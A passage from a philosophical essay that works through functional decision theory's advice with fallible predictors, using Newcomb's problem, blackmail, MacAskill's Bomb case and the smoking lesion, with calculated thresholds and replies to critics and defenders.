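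Slips can also matter when there is no predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a check-up that costs $1,000. An EDT agent who believes she almost always takes the $1 would treat taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit her. She therefore takes the $1, which keeps her belief accurate. An FDT agent reasons that cosmic rays would be no more common if her decision function output "take the $100", so she takes the $100, as does a CDT agent.

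### Where FDT's advice switches

If all the errors are Demon's misreadings, a threshold is easy to find. Let a be the probability that he forecasts one-boxing if the agent's function outputs one-boxing, and let b be the probability that he forecasts two-boxing if it outputs two-boxing. In the original problem, with an opaque box B, her expected utilities are:

- One-boxing: a × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − b) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

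One-boxing is better when a + b is greater than 1.001. If Demon is equally accurate about both choices, so that a and b are both p, she should one-box when p exceeds 0.5005. With unequal accuracies, only the sum matters:

| Accuracy about one-boxers | Accuracy about two-boxers | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
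| 60% | 41% | $600,000 | $591,000 | One box |
| 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| 0% | 100% | $0 | $1,000 | Both |
| 0.2% | 100% | $2,000 | $1,000 | One box |

The Demon in the last row is wrong about 998 of every 1,000 one-boxers, but an FDT agent still takes one box, because a 0.2% chance of $1 million is worth more than $1,000.

Lewis found the same threshold for EDT. In his general formula, the average of the two accuracies has to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001. Lewis adds that r may be somewhat larger, since extra money usually matters less to people who already have a lot. For someone who values a million only a hundred times as much as a thousand, the threshold rises to 0.505.

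If Demon reads the agent perfectly with probability w and otherwise tosses a coin, he is right with probability w + (1 − w)/2, which equals (1 + w)/2. Under the formula, FDT then recommends one-boxing whenever w is greater than r. With the usual payoffs, Demon needs to read her only slightly more than once in a thousand games and can guess the rest of the time. All of this assumes that his forecast depends on her decision function. His accuracy alone can't establish that, because equally accurate predictors may use different methods.

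With transparent boxes, Demon forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and she takes both boxes if box B turns out to be empty. Her two policies are then worth:

- One-boxing on a full box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- Two-boxing on a full box: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. The threshold is lower than in the original problem because the one-boxer gives up $1,000 only when box B is full. When she sees that it is empty, she takes the $1,000.

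If Demon's accuracy differs for one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing is the better policy in the transparent case as long as it makes a full box about 1.001 times as likely as two-boxing does, however small both chances are. Suppose Demon fills box B for one in a million one-boxers and one in two million two-boxers. An FDT agent who sees a full box still leaves the $1,000 behind. If the same Demon used an opaque box, she would take both boxes, because the $1,000 would be certain and one-boxing would raise the expected contents of box B by only 50 cents.

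### Smooth values and a sudden switch

FDT's advice changes abruptly at the threshold, but the expected utilities behind it don't. In the original problem with equal accuracies, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $10,000 to the value of one-boxing and takes $10,000 from the value of two-boxing:

| Accuracy (p) | One-boxing | Two-boxing | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both |
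| 50.04% | $500,400 | $500,600 | Both |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | Either |
| 50.06% | $500,600 | $500,400 | One box |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | One box |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

Any theory on which agents should maximize something will have switches like this. They are harmless by FDT's own measure, since the two options are worth almost the same near the threshold. An agent who thinks Demon is 50.06% accurate when he is really 50.04% accurate will choose the worse option and lose an average of $200 out of about $500,000.

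The averages also don't change abruptly as Demon approaches perfection. Oesterheld and Conitzer, presenting the evidential argument for one-boxing, note that a small error rate leaves that choice's expected value close to $1,000,000. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* says that with an "almost perfect" predictor, it is necessary to determine exactly how decision and prediction are correlated, because this matters a great deal to many theories. Another replies that there is no sudden break between fairly decent predictors and perfect ones.

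Both have a point. Average payoffs change continuously as the error rate falls to zero, but any chance of error allows situations that a perfect Demon rules out, such as a two-boxer facing a full box. FDT gives these rare situations little weight because they contribute little to the average, while a critic who looks only at the person in such a situation will give it full weight.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the two ways of evaluating the choice differ by only $1,000, and an agent who follows FDT still gets $1 million. The difference can be far larger when the rare situation is a disaster.

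### Blackmail with a fallible predictor

Schwarz gives such a case. An agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. Demon, now a blackmailer, has threatened to reveal it unless she makes a single payment of $1. If she refuses, both her secret and his blackmail become public, so he has reason to threaten only people he expects to pay. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". An FDT agent refuses because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz answers that this agent has already received one, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

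He adds that Demon is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an agent who follows FDT might find herself in this position. He also specifies that she is certain she will never be in a similar one again, so she can't be refusing in order to discourage future blackmailers, which would be a good reason for a CDT agent to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result in their own paper. They adapt a case from Soares and Fallenstein in which a blackmailer writes a program that will publish information incriminating both her and the agent, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours will stop it. In the first version of the case, the blackmailer predicts perfectly and runs the program only if the agent would pay, so she never blackmails FDT agents, who would refuse.

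They then suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly forecasting that a refuser will pay. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses to pay when she receives the letter, "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly".

If the blackmailer errs more often, the FDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she would pay, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. Paying and refusing cost the same at 0.1%, so the intended figure was probably 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

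This passage already answers a dispute in the comments on Schwarz's October 2022 post. A commenter named James objected that Schwarz had FDT's advice wrong. James suggested that people feel the size of the demand should matter. If exposure would cost $100,000, one should probably refuse to pay $99,000 and probably agree to pay $1. James said this is also what FDT recommends. If there is some probability that the blackmailer threatens people unconditionally, an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand, and can use FDT to calculate how small it has to be. Schwarz conceded that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he said that there is still some highly reliable blackmailer whom FDT recommends refusing, and he asked where the major mistake was supposed to be.

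### How reliable the blackmailer must be

Neither of them does the calculation, but James's figures are enough to reconstruct it. Suppose first that Demon threatens everyone he expects to pay and nobody else, and that his forecast is right with probability p whatever the agent's policy. If she would pay, he threatens her with probability p, and she loses $1. If she would refuse, he threatens her by mistake with probability 1 − p, and she loses $100,000.

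| Accuracy (p) | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | FDT recommends | Largest demand worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.90 | $10,000 | Pay | $11,111 |
| 99% | $0.99 | $1,000 | Pay | $1,010 |
| 99.99% | $1.00 | $10 | Pay | $10 |
| 99.999% | $1.00 | $1.00 | Almost no difference | $1.00 |
| 99.9999% | $1.00 | $0.10 | Refuse | $0.10 |

Refusing is better only when p exceeds 100,000/100,001, or about 0.99999. The 99% accuracy in the usual Newcomb story falls far short of that, so an FDT agent would pay such a Demon the dollar. If he demanded $99,000 instead, she would refuse as long as he was right more than about 50.3% of the time, whereas a selfish CDT agent would pay to save the remaining $1,000.

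James had a different kind of error in mind. Suppose Demon threatens the agent with probability q without considering what she would do, and otherwise predicts her perfectly. If she would pay, she always receives a threat and loses $1. If she would refuse, she receives one with probability q and loses q × $100,000 on average. So she should refuse only when q is below 1 in 100,000. The two kinds of error give nearly the same threshold because, under both, payers almost always receive threats and refusers very rarely do.

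In general, an FDT agent refuses if the chance that a refuser is threatened, divided by the chance that a payer is threatened, is less than the demand divided by the harm. MacAskill's Bomb case has a similar threshold, with death in place of exposure. A blackmailer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether she should refuse. If he threatens everybody in a town where only one person in a million would refuse, and predicts every time that the victim will pay, he is right 99.9999% of the time. An FDT agent who moves to this town should still pay him, because he would have threatened her whatever her policy was.

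It also shows what is wrong with an argument that an earlier commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* made in 2019. The commenter wrote that if the blackmailer can err, the situations where CDT does better are less likely than those where FDT does better, "so FDT still comes out ahead". If Demon is 99% accurate, he threatens 99% of payers and only 1% of refusers, but refusers still lose about a thousand times as much on average as payers. An FDT agent has to weigh each situation by what she stands to lose in it, so she pays.

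### Who was right

James was right that FDT doesn't always rule out paying blackmail, and that the missing detail was how the blackmailer errs. No human blackmailer could predict a stranger's response with an error rate below 1 in 100,000, so in ordinary life an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who demanded $1.

But James was wrong to treat this as a refutation. Schwarz needed only one possible case, and any accuracy between about 99.999% and 100% provides it. James's quotation of the first clarification lacks the words "but extremely reliable", which appear in the current version of the post. Schwarz's description of FDT is correct if "extremely" means at least 99.999%, but without those words, whether it is correct depends on the predictor's accuracy, which he hadn't specified.

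James couldn't dismiss the remaining case as far-fetched either, because the same comment compares thought experiments to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code, and says it doesn't matter how contrived they are. James claims that FDT passes all of them. Schwarz replies that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in the post.

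The disagreement is clearer with numbers. Suppose Demon is 99.9999% accurate, and there are ten million people who would refuse and ten million who would pay. He threatens about ten of the refusers, who lose about $1,000,000 in total, and nearly all of the payers, who lose almost $10,000,000 in total. Refusing is clearly the better policy for the group, saving about 90 cents per person. But each of the ten threatened refusers loses $100,000 that she could have kept by paying a dollar, and she knows this when she refuses.

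However accurate Demon is, refusing saves an agent at most $1 on average, because paying costs only $1. Just above the threshold, it saves her a fraction of a cent. But once she has been threatened, refusing costs her $99,999 more than paying, whatever Demon's accuracy. Expected utility changes smoothly at the threshold, which makes FDT's switch from paying to refusing look harmless beforehand, but the switch makes a large difference to someone who has received a threat. Under FDT, she should pay $1 if Demon's accuracy is slightly below the threshold, and refuse and lose $100,000 if it is slightly above. An FDT agent can reply that the average already counts the $100,000 losses at their full size. That is true, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks she should stop averaging once she knows she has been threatened.

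One way to defend refusing is to deny that she knows this. In 2020 a reader pointed Schwarz to an argument by dxu, a LessWrong commenter, that the person facing the threat could be either the real agent or a hypothetical version of her whom the blackmailer is considering. According to dxu, her decision settles which she is, so she is almost certainly real if she pays and very likely hypothetical if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The defence works best against an infallible blackmailer, because he never threatens a real refuser. A fallible one does, and the ten refusers in the example would be wrong to think they were hypothetical.

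Schwarz's alternative to FDT, a CDT agent who cares about more than her own payoff, can resist blackmail too. If she is proud enough, she would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit, so blackmailers who can foresee her refusal leave her alone. But her pride doesn't depend on the blackmailer's accuracy, so she would also refuse a Demon who was only 99% accurate. An FDT agent would pay this Demon, because people who refuse him lose $1,000 on average to save 99 cents.

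## Choosing a certain loss when the predictor has erred

An FDT agent who refuses to pay blackmail can lose a great deal because the blackmailer wrongly expected her to pay. A mistaken prediction can also hurt her in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000. Demon predicts what the agent would do if she saw that box B was empty. He puts $1,000,000 in box B if he expects her to take only that box, and leaves it empty if he expects her to take both. He is right 99% of the time.

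Suppose the agent sees that box B is empty. If she follows FDT, she still takes only that box and leaves the $1,000, so she gets nothing.

Demon's forecast depends on F(empty), the output of her decision function for someone who sees an empty box. If that output is "one box", Demon will probably fill box B. She can then take both boxes, because his forecast doesn't depend on what she does with a full one. Suppose 10,000 FDT agents play, along with 10,000 agents who take both boxes whatever they see, and Demon is right about exactly 99% of each group:

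| | FDT agents | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | 9,900, who get $1,001,000 each | 100, who get $1,001,000 each |
| Box B is empty | 100, who get nothing | 9,900, who get $1,000 each |
| Average over all 10,000 | $990,990 | $11,000 |

The FDT agents win about 90 times as much on average, and their policy is better as long as Demon is right more than about 50.025% of the time. But 100 of them face an empty box and turn down $1,000, even though nothing they do now will get them the million. Each can work out that Demon left the box empty because he wrongly expected her to take both.

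### If Demon never erred

If the Demon were infallible, no FDT agent would ever see an empty box. The LessWrong post *Coherent care* gives the updateless argument that leaving the $1,000 is the best policy "because then in fact we see a full box".

Soares builds a general defence of FDT on this idea in the exchange MIRI published. He holds that an agent's power to decide comes entirely from her ability to make some outcomes contradictory. In the termite case, for example, she can't affect whether she has termites, but by refusing to pay she makes it impossible for Demon's letter to arrive when her house has no termites.

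Soares suggests that an agent holding the letter should assume she doesn't yet know whether her universe is contradictory. To predict what she would do, Demon has to imagine her holding the letter in a sound house. If she would refuse, he can't send it to her there without making his claim false. An agent in front of an empty box can reason the same way. If she is going to leave the $1,000, an infallible Demon would have foreseen it and filled the box, so the empty box she seems to see can't be real.

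Soares's correspondent suspects that problems with perfect predictors are self-contradictory. Soares replies that the same is true of any decision by a deterministic agent, who has to consider options she will not take.

He also says that the termite problem still works if Demon is right only 99% of the time. FDT gives the same advice in that case, but this defence of it fails because an agent facing a fallible Demon can make a bad outcome rare but not impossible. Soares allows for this by saying that a decision theory should make bad futures impossible, "or at least very unlikely". But the 100 agents with empty boxes can't conclude that their boxes aren't really empty, so their reason for leaving the $1,000 must still apply after the unlikely outcome has happened.

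### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case he calls Bomb, in which the agent loses her life instead of $1,000. Two open boxes, Left and Right, stand in front of her, and she must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death.

Demon, who died long ago, ran a simulation of the agent to forecast which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he forecast Right, and nothing in Left if he forecast Left. He made only one mistake in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts. He left the agent a note saying that he had forecast Right and put the bomb in Left.

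The agent is happy, and she is the last person in the universe. She knows that she will never meet anyone again, and that she will never face another choice that someone has forecast. These details take away the ordinary reasons for standing firm, such as protecting a reputation or discouraging the next blackmailer. (The $100 has to stand for some small loss of utility, since she has nobody to pay.)

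CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right, but FDT recommends Left because if her decision function output "Left", the simulation would also have chosen Left, Demon would not have placed the bomb, and she would have saved $100.

Demon's forecast is wrong only if the agent now takes Left instead of paying the $100. An FDT agent knows it is wrong because she knows that she will follow FDT and take Left.

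MacAskill's argument uses a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs:

1. An agent who is certain of what each option will bring her should take the best one.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that Left will bring a slow death and that Right will cost her $100, and she would much rather lose the $100.
3. So she should take Right.
4. FDT tells her to take Left.
5. So FDT is wrong.

Some people object to the second step because a careful reasoner is never certain of anything she observes. MacAskill answers that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever she counts as evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. The second answer is enough to meet the objection. Suppose burning to death is as bad for an agent as losing $10 million. If she updates on what she sees, she should pay the $100 unless she thinks the chance of a live bomb is below 1 in 100,000. Someone who is looking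 at a bomb and reading a note about it will think the chance is far higher.

The first step is more open to dispute, because Guaranteed Payoffs rules out much more than taking the bomb. An agent who leaves $1,000 beside a full box violates it. So does a hitchhiker who cares only about money and survival but pays the driver once she is safely in the city. Anyone who thinks this hitchhiker should pay has already rejected the principle and needs another reason to take Right. One that is easy to find is that the agent in Bomb gets nothing in return for her death, while the hitchhiker has at least had her ride and the agent with the full box has her million.

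Functional decision theorists complained to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that it is unfair to describe the agent as burning herself "for no benefit", because she benefits from having an algorithm that would take Left. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger replies that when the agent acts, she knows for certain that taking Left will bring her nothing good.

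### When FDT takes the bomb

FDT's recommendation depends on Demon's error rate, e, and the harm of burning to death, D, measured in dollars. Assume Demon predicts what the agent would do if they found a bomb in Left.

If she would take Left even then, he leaves the bomb out unless he makes a mistake, so her policy costs her e × D on average. If she would take Right, he almost always puts the bomb in, so it costs her almost exactly $100. FDT therefore recommends Left when e × D is less than about $100.

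With MacAskill's error rate, this is true for any D below $10²⁶. The agent can dread burning as much as she likes and FDT will still tell her to take Left, unless she would refuse to run the slightest risk of it at any price. Few people are like that, since most will accept a small risk of death to save themselves some trouble. If D is $10 million, FDT's advice changes with the error rate as follows:

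| Demon's error rate | Average cost of taking Left | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | Right |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | Almost no difference |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | Left |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | Far less than a cent | Left |

At the usual 99% accuracy, an FDT agent would pay the $100 to avoid any harm worse than about $10,000. MacAskill's Demon is so much more accurate that if eight billion people each played Bomb once a second, he would make about one mistake every four million years. In the empty-box game, the predictor needs hardly any accuracy for FDT's advice to hold, because a mistake costs the agent only $1,000 and she stands to win $1 million.

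FDT recommends Left only if the agent was also nearly sure of the whole story from the start. She might suspect, for example, that Demon is a fraud who plants a bomb for everyone. Any chance that the bomb is there whatever she would do adds to e, so with D at $10 million, an FDT agent pays the $100 if her prior probability for such possibilities is above 1 in 100,000. A commenter on the post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* likewise says that even a tiny doubt about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. In real life, an FDT agent would therefore almost certainly take Right. This doesn't answer MacAskill, because he is entitled to stipulate that she has no such doubts.

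### Judging the choice from the start

Demski thinks Guaranteed Payoffs begs the question, because the two sides disagree about what it means to maximize utility. He takes FDT to maximize prior expected utility, and by that measure the agent who takes Right fails. Her policy costs her about $100, whereas a policy of taking Left costs next to nothing. He adds that MacAskill had to include Demon's error rate to set up the case, so the problem specifies prior odds, which overwhelmingly favor people who would take Left.

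On this view, it matters how the bomb got there. Suppose two agents face identical boxes with identical live bombs in Left, but Demon planted the first bomb because of his forecast and the second fell in by accident. Each agent will burn to death if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right. Under FDT, the first agent should take Left and the second should take Right. Demski accepts this kind of result and says the two are, for FDT, radically different decision problems. A critic will answer that the first agent has no more to gain from taking Left than the second does.

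Demski shows that FDT's advice is coherent, since taking Left maximizes a definite quantity, but he doesn't explain why the agent should still care about that quantity. It is an average over many ways things might have gone. In nearly all of them there is no bomb, and she knows there is one.

A game in Weatherson (2024), *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Analysis*, helps to show how strange such an average can be as a guide. The predictor in the paper is also called Demon. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon can't see the coin, but he has already forecast Chooser's strategy with near-perfect accuracy. He hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs are these:

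| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible player announces "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent announces "Down", because Demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails and give her 44. Her average over heads and tails is 42. A version of CDT that Weatherson takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends "Up" on tails as well. Demon then learns nothing from the announcement, so he guesses at random, and Chooser averages 127.

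Most of that 127 comes from the prize of 400, which Chooser can win only if the coin lands heads. Weatherson points out that if the prize were below 60, the EDT agent would have the higher average. Neither theory's advice on tails depends on the prize, so he doubts that average winnings can show which advice is better.

An agent who maximized prior expected utility would, on seeing tails, announce "Up" if the prize for heads was above 60 and "Down" if it was below, even though she would know by then that she couldn't win the prize. Similarly, the FDT agent in Bomb takes Left because of the $100 she would have saved if there had been no bomb.

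Weatherson counts Levinstein and Soares's theory as one of this kind, and he doesn't object to such theories appealing to average winnings. He thinks there are separate arguments against these theories, especially in cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake, but he leaves those for another occasion.

### A bet she has already lost

Some defenders compare the agent who finds the bomb to someone who has made a good bet and lost. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who says that condemning the agent is like calling plane crash victims morons for boarding. The passengers made a sensible decision and had terrible luck. Demski makes the same comparison with a gambler who complains after the dice have fallen.

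But when the passengers boarded, they didn't know the plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane will crash, and boards anyway because planes rarely crash.

A better comparison is with a gambler who has lost and could walk away without paying, as in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Demon tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the coin lands tails and Demon explains all this, an agent who maximizes prior expected utility hands over $100 and gets nothing in return. Demon has made no mistake about her. She pays because people who wouldn't pay on tails never get the $10,000.

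Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to take Left, since Bomb differs only in its odds and stakes. But the comparison with lost bets will not persuade someone who thinks she should keep her $100 once the coin has landed.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay would cost him money, so he attacks only if he expects payment. A company that would refuse is almost never attacked, but once in 10²⁴ times the criminal wrongly expects it to pay, and it loses its data. The post describes this loss as a consequence of following a good policy, and argues that players in games often accept a loss in one situation to gain in others.

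This makes FDT's advice look less bizarre, though a real company, unlike the agent in Bomb, also has to think about the next attack. Game theory doesn't clearly support taking Left either. Subgame perfection, a common standard for games played in stages, requires each move to be the player's best from the point at which she makes it. By that standard, the company should pay once it has lost access to its data, and the agent should take Right. The post doesn't claim otherwise. It describes whether to honor a commitment that is no longer beneficial as one of the oldest disputes in game theory, and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle it.

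### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't specify what Demon showed the simulation, and FDT's advice depends on it.

Suppose the simulated agent saw two closed boxes and no note. Demon's forecast then depends on what the agent would do in that situation, not on how she would respond to a bomb. Her best policy is to take Left unless she finds a bomb in it. With this policy, she nearly always saves the $100 and never burns. Under FDT, she should therefore take Right in this version when she sees the bomb, as MacAskill would also advise.

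If the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note, the same policy works badly. Demon finds that she would take Right, so he plants the bomb, and she pays $100 almost every time, so FDT recommends Left in this case.

Demon might instead have tried to show the simulation the same note the real agent would eventually read, but that isn't always possible. An agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts, and then no note could be correct.

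A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* uses this last difficulty to argue that MacAskill misapplies FDT. The agent might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right, so she has eight policies to compare instead of two. If Demon always left a truthful note, an agent who defied it would make him wrong every time, which contradicts his error rate. He must leave such notes very rarely, if at all. The commenter concludes that FDT would nearly always tell an agent who reads about a bomb to take Right. Another commenter thinks she should take Right if Demon made his forecast without considering how she would respond to the note, but Left if he forecast her response to this very note.

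The second commenter seems correct, and MacAskill can easily repair the case. He can have Demon predict how the agent would respond to one particular observation, the bomb and the note, as MacDermott and colleagues do with transparent boxes. Demon can then have any error rate without contradiction, and under FDT the agent should take Left.

### Could she be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent knows she will burn. In a faithful simulation, the simulated agent sees the same bomb and reads the same note, and she can't tell that she is simulated. The real agent therefore can't tell that she is real. If she is the simulated agent, taking Left harms nobody and leads Demon to put no bomb in Left.

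The post supports this with a thought experiment called Identical Rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts the agent to sleep in one of two identical rooms, depending on how it lands. When she wakes up, she can take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. She should take it, because it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, because she can't know whether it did. According to the post, MacAskill asks a question like that when he assumes that the agent is facing a real bomb.

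Suppose she accepts that she might be the simulation, and wants the real agent to do well whichever of them she is. She can then weigh the causal effects of taking Left. Let s be her probability of being the simulation. Taking Left saves the real agent $100 if she is the simulation, and does harm worth D − $100 if she is real. If D is $10 million, she should take Left only if s is above about 99.999%.

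How high s should be depends on what she is going to do. If she would take Left, the simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real one sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ games. When she sees a bomb, she can therefore be almost sure that she is the simulation, and Left is the better choice. If she would take Right, both of them see a bomb almost every time. On a simple count, she is about as likely to be real as simulated, and she should take Right. Either choice makes sense for an agent who expects to make it. So to justify Left, she needs FDT or some other reason to compare the two policies as wholes, in addition to her uncertainty about whether she is real.

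Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to the idea that the agent could be the simulation. The first is that she knows she is conscious, and MacAskill could stipulate that the simulation isn't. A defender can answer that if her consciousness affects her decision, an unconscious simulation may decide differently, which would make Demon less accurate. If it doesn't, the simulation will go through the same steps, including insisting that it is conscious, so it is hard to see how her own insistence could show her which one she is.

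The second objection is stronger. Decision theorists usually allow agents to be selfish. If a selfish agent is the simulation, the $100 she saves will belong to someone else. Her choice affects her own welfare only if she is real, and then taking Left kills her. She should therefore take Right however likely she is to be the simulation. The post tries to avoid this by holding that she is both of them at different times. But only agents who think of themselves in that way, or who care about the real agent for some other reason, can use the argument, and FDT was supposed to give advice to agents whatever they value.

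FDT's recommendation of Left doesn't depend on Demon having run a simulation. A commenter on the same post asks what would change if Demon had carefully analysed the agent's brain instead. His forecast would still depend on her decision function, so FDT would still recommend Left, even though she couldn't be one of Demon's simulations. Another commenter agrees that FDT doesn't require the agent to wonder whether she is in a simulation.

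The post also grants that an agent who takes Left will burn if the predictor has made a mistake, but says the probability of this is about zero. In MacAskill's case, the predictor has made a mistake, so a real agent who takes Left because she thinks she is almost certainly the simulation burns to death, even though the odds favor her belief.

### Is the case too rare to count?

The remaining defense is that Bomb is too improbable to count against FDT. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* emphasizes that an agent who would take Left virtually never finds a bomb there. A commenter goes further, saying that for such an agent, the scene MacAskill describes is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination. One can ask how she would respond to a bomb even if she never sees one, just as one can ask what she would do if the sky turned green. Another commenter objects that if something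 is happening to her, it is real by definition.

If Demon were infallible, the first commenter would be right that an agent who takes Left never finds a bomb there. But Demon can err, so there is a small chance that she will, and MacAskill asks what she should do if that happens.

Finding a bomb is also rare only for people who would take Left, since people who would take Right find one almost every time they play. Suppose the agent isn't sure which kind of person she is and gives each a probability of 50%. After reading the note, she should lower her probability of taking Left to about 1 in 10²⁴ and conclude that she is about to pay the $100. FDT advises her to take Left, which almost nobody who reads such a note will do, but she can still ask whether the advice is good.

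Bentham's Bulldog says that the rarity of the case doesn't matter, and gives another in which the awkward situation is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates each sleeper to find out whether she would painfully cut off her own leg thirty years after waking up. He wakes only those he expects would do it. Under FDT, an agent who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg, as long as losing it is less than about 99.9% as bad for her as never waking up.

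In this case the predictor is nearly always right about FDT agents, so nearly all of them wake up and have to go through with it. A defender therefore can't dismiss their situation as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident. In the empty-box game, too, one FDT agent in a hundred ends up with nothing.

The blogger, writing as omnizoid, had already argued about a similar case with Heighn, a defender of FDT, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. In that version, a predictor creates only people who he expects will cut off their legs. Heighn says that an agent's decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, where a decision to keep her legs would stop him from creating her. omnizoid replies that she decides only after she exists, and by then there is no chance that she doesn't exist. A commenter suggests that the two writers really disagree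 about whether someone can be mistaken about her own existence, which leads back to the question of whether she might be a simulation.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply from 2026, complains that people who construct cases against FDT subject it to scrutiny that they would never apply to any other way of making decisions. The complaint has some force against cases in which someone simply punishes FDT agents for following FDT, but Bomb isn't one of them. Demon cares only about which box the agent would take, so the case seems fair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set. It even counts in FDT's favor by their test of average utility, since agents who would take Left do almost $100 better on average than agents who would take Right.

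## Predictions, mere correlations and impossible suppositions

FDT recommends taking the bomb only because Demon's forecast depended on the agent's decision function. If an equally accurate Demon had made a forecast that didn't depend on that function, an FDT agent would pay the $100 and live. FDT therefore needs a way to distinguish predictions that depend on the agent's decision function from mere correlations, and its critics doubt that anyone can provide one.

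### The smoking lesion

The usual example of a mere correlation is the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. Everyone else has a 1% chance. An agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

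Yudkowsky and Soares show that renaming the parts of Newcomb's problem produces this one:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Take only box B | Refrain |
| Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Disposition to two-box | Lesion |
| Box B full | No cancer |
| Box B empty | Cancer |

The expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes for the same reason that she takes both boxes. An FDT agent takes one box, but she smokes because nothing in her body computes her decision function's output before the cancer develops.

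To calculate this, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion enjoy smoking and people without it value it at −$1. FDT takes an agent's goals as an input, so it has one output for those who enjoy smoking and another for those who don't. An agent with the lesion sets the first output without knowing that it is hers. Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion, and that she would refrain if she didn't have it. If the first output is "smoke", her expected utility is 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500. If it is "refrain", her expected utility is $500,000. Her chance of cancer is the same in both calculations, so she smokes.

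It is strange that an agent who calculates so carefully doesn't know whether she likes smoking. Ellery Eells made this objection in 1984, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept it. They call the problem "badly confused" and include it only because of its history. Their complaint that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents doesn't apply to FDT agents. In their model, FDT agents with the lesion smoke and those without it refrain, so smoking is correlated with cancer.

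Statisticians find the example less troubling. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats it as ordinary confounding, in which a third factor influences both the act and the outcome, and uses it throughout as a relatively uncontroversial illustration. Sjölander's model has one variable for the theory an agent follows and another for her beliefs about the population, so it can describe an EDT agent living among people who choose differently. This makes the statistics consistent. But if an agent strictly follows a theory, a lesion could influence her only by changing her beliefs or desires, and she might notice the change.

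### Two Demons with the same record

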